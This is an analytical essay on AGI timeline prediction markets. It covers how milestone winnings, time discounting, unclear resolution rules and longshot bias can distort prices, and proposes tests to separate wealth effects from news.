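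That leaves the leaders of AI companies, whose forecasts Todd found the most accurate. They probably know more than anyone else about next year's models. But their record covers 18 months in which AI moved quickly, and because they have products to sell, they would have sounded optimistic in a slow period too.

### What the timeline questions say now

Prices and forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from questions with very different wording. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists the rules and prices of Kalshi's main contract. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* tracks a Polymarket contract that has since expired.

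| Venue | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Spring 2026 | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Polymarket | OpenAI or its representative announces that it has created AGI | End of 2025 | 0.1 cents for 2025 |
| Manifold | Someone creates and publicly announces an AI that learns and solves problems much as a human does | May 2026 | 3% before 2027 |
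| Metaculus | An AI passes the four tests, including the Turing test and the model car | Second half of 2026 | Median November 2030 |
| Expert panel | Most panellists agree that an AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Spring 2026 | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The panel's date needs adjusting before it can be compared with the others. The median expert gave an 80% chance that general AI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

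In spring 2026, Kalshi's market gave a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, while Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* stood at 3%. Kalshi's contract depends on one company, but a statement from OpenAI is enough to satisfy it, whereas Manifold's moderators have to agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects no AGI for 30 years could still sensibly buy Kalshi's contract.

Prices have also not simply followed the gains of milestone winners. Early in 2025, a comment on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?* quoted the Kalshi contract for the end of the decade at 65%. By spring 2026, it had fallen to 44%. In between, AI won olympiad gold and the laboratories' revenue was almost double what forecasters expected, so traders who were optimistic about milestones should have gained money.

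Forecasters on Metaculus don't win anything, but their median date for general AI moved the same way and then back. *Forecasting AGI* put the median at the middle of 2030 in February 2025. A discussion on Manifold put it at May 2033 on 24 December 2025. By the second half of 2026, it was November 2030. Metaculus's median for "weakly general" AI also became earlier during 2026, moving from June 2028 to September 2027.

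Changes in belief alone can therefore shift a timeline forecast by about three years in either direction within a year. Any wealth effect on Kalshi in 2025 was smaller than the opposing information effects, though the size of those effects is uncertain because the contract depends on OpenAI.

The most recent revision again involved no bets. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters now expect an AI that can replace a laboratory's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. The most optimistic of them had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to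 AI.

Traders bet far more money on AI milestones than on timelines. Drew reported in The Information (*When Will We Reach AGI*) that bets on the release of one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. The Polymarket contract on an AGI announcement in 2025 attracted $358,000 from about 1,000 traders over its life. If winners on a single model release moved a few percent of that $10 million into a timeline contract, they could dominate it.

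Some of those winners may know things that others don't. Drew also described companies trying to stop employees from betting with confidential information. An employee who knows a model's release date can make a lot of money betting on it, but that profit is almost no evidence of how well they can judge when general AI will arrive.

Timeline contracts with close deadlines move some money the other way, to the sceptics. The "yes" buyers in Polymarket's 2025 contract lost their whole stake, and Manifold lists a separate question for each year into the 2040s, so sceptics gain each year that general AI doesn't arrive. The transfers are small, since someone who buys "no" at 97 cents gains only 3 cents. They are also weak evidence about timelines, because a trader who expects general AI in 2035 and one who expects it in 2070 would both have bought "no" for 2025.

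### Other reasons a distant price can be wrong

A timeline price may look too high or too low for reasons unrelated to past winnings. One is that long bets lock up money, and the basket bet is an example. The person who took the 2030 version risked $3,000 for every $1,000 of profit, a return of about 33% over nearly eight years, or 3.8% a year. A critic pointed out that index funds could be expected to return more. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered a series of two-year contracts as an alternative, which would have freed the money more often.

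In 2024, after both men had conceded, Manifold still gave them a 9% chance of winning the 2026 version. There was some chance of a technicality, such as laboratories no longer publishing scores on the benchmarks. Buying "no" at 91 and holding it until the end of 2025 also offered only a 10% gain, so few people had much reason to correct the price.

Money may also be worth less if general AI arrives. Several people replying to the bet said that they would hardly care about winning $1,000 in such a world, and one wrote that money is worth nothing to the dead. A commenter on the newsletter Hyperdimensional found it hard even to estimate what a correct bet on general AI would be worth after the event. If a trader believes the probability is p and a dollar will be worth only a fraction v as much after general AI arrives, the highest price at which she would buy "yes" is

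pv / (pv + 1 − p).

With a belief of 45% and v of one half, she would pay at most 29 cents. If everyone thought like this, the market price would be too low, by as much as many of the wealth effects in the earlier examples. Fast and Slow, who put the chance of general AI by some year at 70% and 20%, would trade as if they believed 54% and 11%. If they had equal money, the contract would cost 32 cents instead of 45. After Fast had won eight ninths of the money, it would cost 49 cents. The two errors almost cancel out, so a price near the average opinion doesn't show that the market is free of either error.

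The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky found a way around this problem when they bet on the end of the world. Caplan paid in advance, and Yudkowsky will owe him the winnings if the world is still here in 2030. Exchanges can't easily copy this arrangement, because they require both sides to put up their stakes when they trade.

Unclear rules are another cause. The Manifold question on 2027 defined AGI by its general ability to learn and reason. Its creator planned to follow the general consensus but later left the site, so moderators now decide. One trader blamed the price's fall in 2025 on fading enthusiasm after OpenAI's o3 model. Another thought traders had realised that moderators would judge more conservatively than the creator. If the second trader was right, the price fell without anyone changing their opinion of AI, and a researcher could easily mistake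 that for a wealth effect.

Finally, traders may overpay for unlikely outcomes. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* found that purchases below 10 cents on Polymarket lost 19.3 cents per dollar. But that estimate rests on a few events with heavy spending. Grouping related contracts and giving each event equal weight turned the loss into a gain of 4.1 cents per dollar. AGI contracts come in groups with successive deadlines, so it isn't obvious which figure applies to them.

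Prices are less extreme when the payout is further away. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that Kalshi prices more than a month before the result lean towards 50% in nearly every category, although it had no category for AI. By its average estimate for that distance, events priced at 15 cents happen about 9% of the time, and those priced at 44 cents about 42%. This could explain part of Kalshi's 15% for an announcement before 2027, but hardly any of its 44% for 2030.

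### Telling winnings from news

News can move a timeline price as soon as an outcome is known, but winnings can move it only once traders have the money. Suppose a milestone happens on 1 December and the contract pays out on 31 December. Fast and Slow start with equal money, and the milestone contract again costs 60 cents. If the milestone leads both to raise their probability of general AI by 4 points, the timeline contract moves as follows.

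| Date | News only | Winnings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November | 45 cents | 45 cents | 45 cents |
| 1 December, outcome known | 49 cents | 45 cents | 49 cents |
| 31 December, payout | 49 cents | 53 cents | 57 cents |

A researcher could collect many such milestones and measure how much timeline prices move, on average, around each of the two dates. A rise on the payout date, when nothing new has happened in AI, would point to a wealth effect.

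This distinction is less clear in real markets, because Fast doesn't have to wait for the payout. Once everyone knows the milestone has happened, she can sell her contracts at about 99 cents and buy timeline contracts the same afternoon. Some of the wealth effect would then fall on 1 December, and the researcher would count it as news.

Polymarket's public trading record can be used to separate a wealth effect from a response to news, because it shows which accounts held the winning contracts and what they bought next. News should bring in buyers whether or not they had bet on the milestone, whereas a wealth effect should come mainly from accounts that had just won, roughly in proportion to their gains. Winners may also respond more to the news because they already believed in fast progress, so they should be compared with accounts that held similar timeline positions but no milestone contracts.

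Winnings from unrelated subjects would give a cleaner test. If someone who holds a timeline contract makes $50,000 on an election or a cryptocurrency, the payout contains no news about AI, so any later increase in their bets on general AI must come from having more money or from the confidence that winning brings. The researcher could then estimate what share of a typical windfall goes into timeline contracts and apply it to winnings from AI milestone contracts.

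One such trader has already appeared on Manifold. In a comment on the 2027 question, three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which run a trading account together without supervision, reported finding mispriced weather markets and placing Kelly-sized bets. They also argued that 2027 was too early for AGI. If such an account bet its weather profits on that opinion, its skill at weather markets would move the AGI price.

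Metaculus, which has no payouts, could serve as a control. If Kalshi's probability rises by 6 points around a payout while the Metaculus forecast for the same date rises by 2, the extra 4 points may come from winnings. The comparison only works if the two sites have similar questions, and at present they don't.

A commenter on Hyperdimensional noted that losing traders have an incentive to drop out of a zero-sum market. If they leave with their remaining money, the winners' share of the wealth in the market rises more than it would from payouts alone. A study of winners' purchases alone would miss this effect.

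None of the studies of Kalshi and Polymarket trading described in earlier sections ran any of these tests on AI markets, though the records exist. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* uses a public dataset of every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to March 2026, including $260 million of purchases across 1,016 events in the Tech category.

There may be too few of those events to detect the effect. Suppose a timeline price typically moves 3 points up or down in the days around a payout for unrelated reasons, and the wealth effect averages 1 point. A researcher would need about 36 independent payout dates to detect it. But many AI contracts share a deadline of 31 December, so dozens of payouts may amount to a single date each year, and collecting 36 such dates would take 36 years. Most of the evidence would have to come from contracts that settle at different times during the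 year, such as those on model releases.
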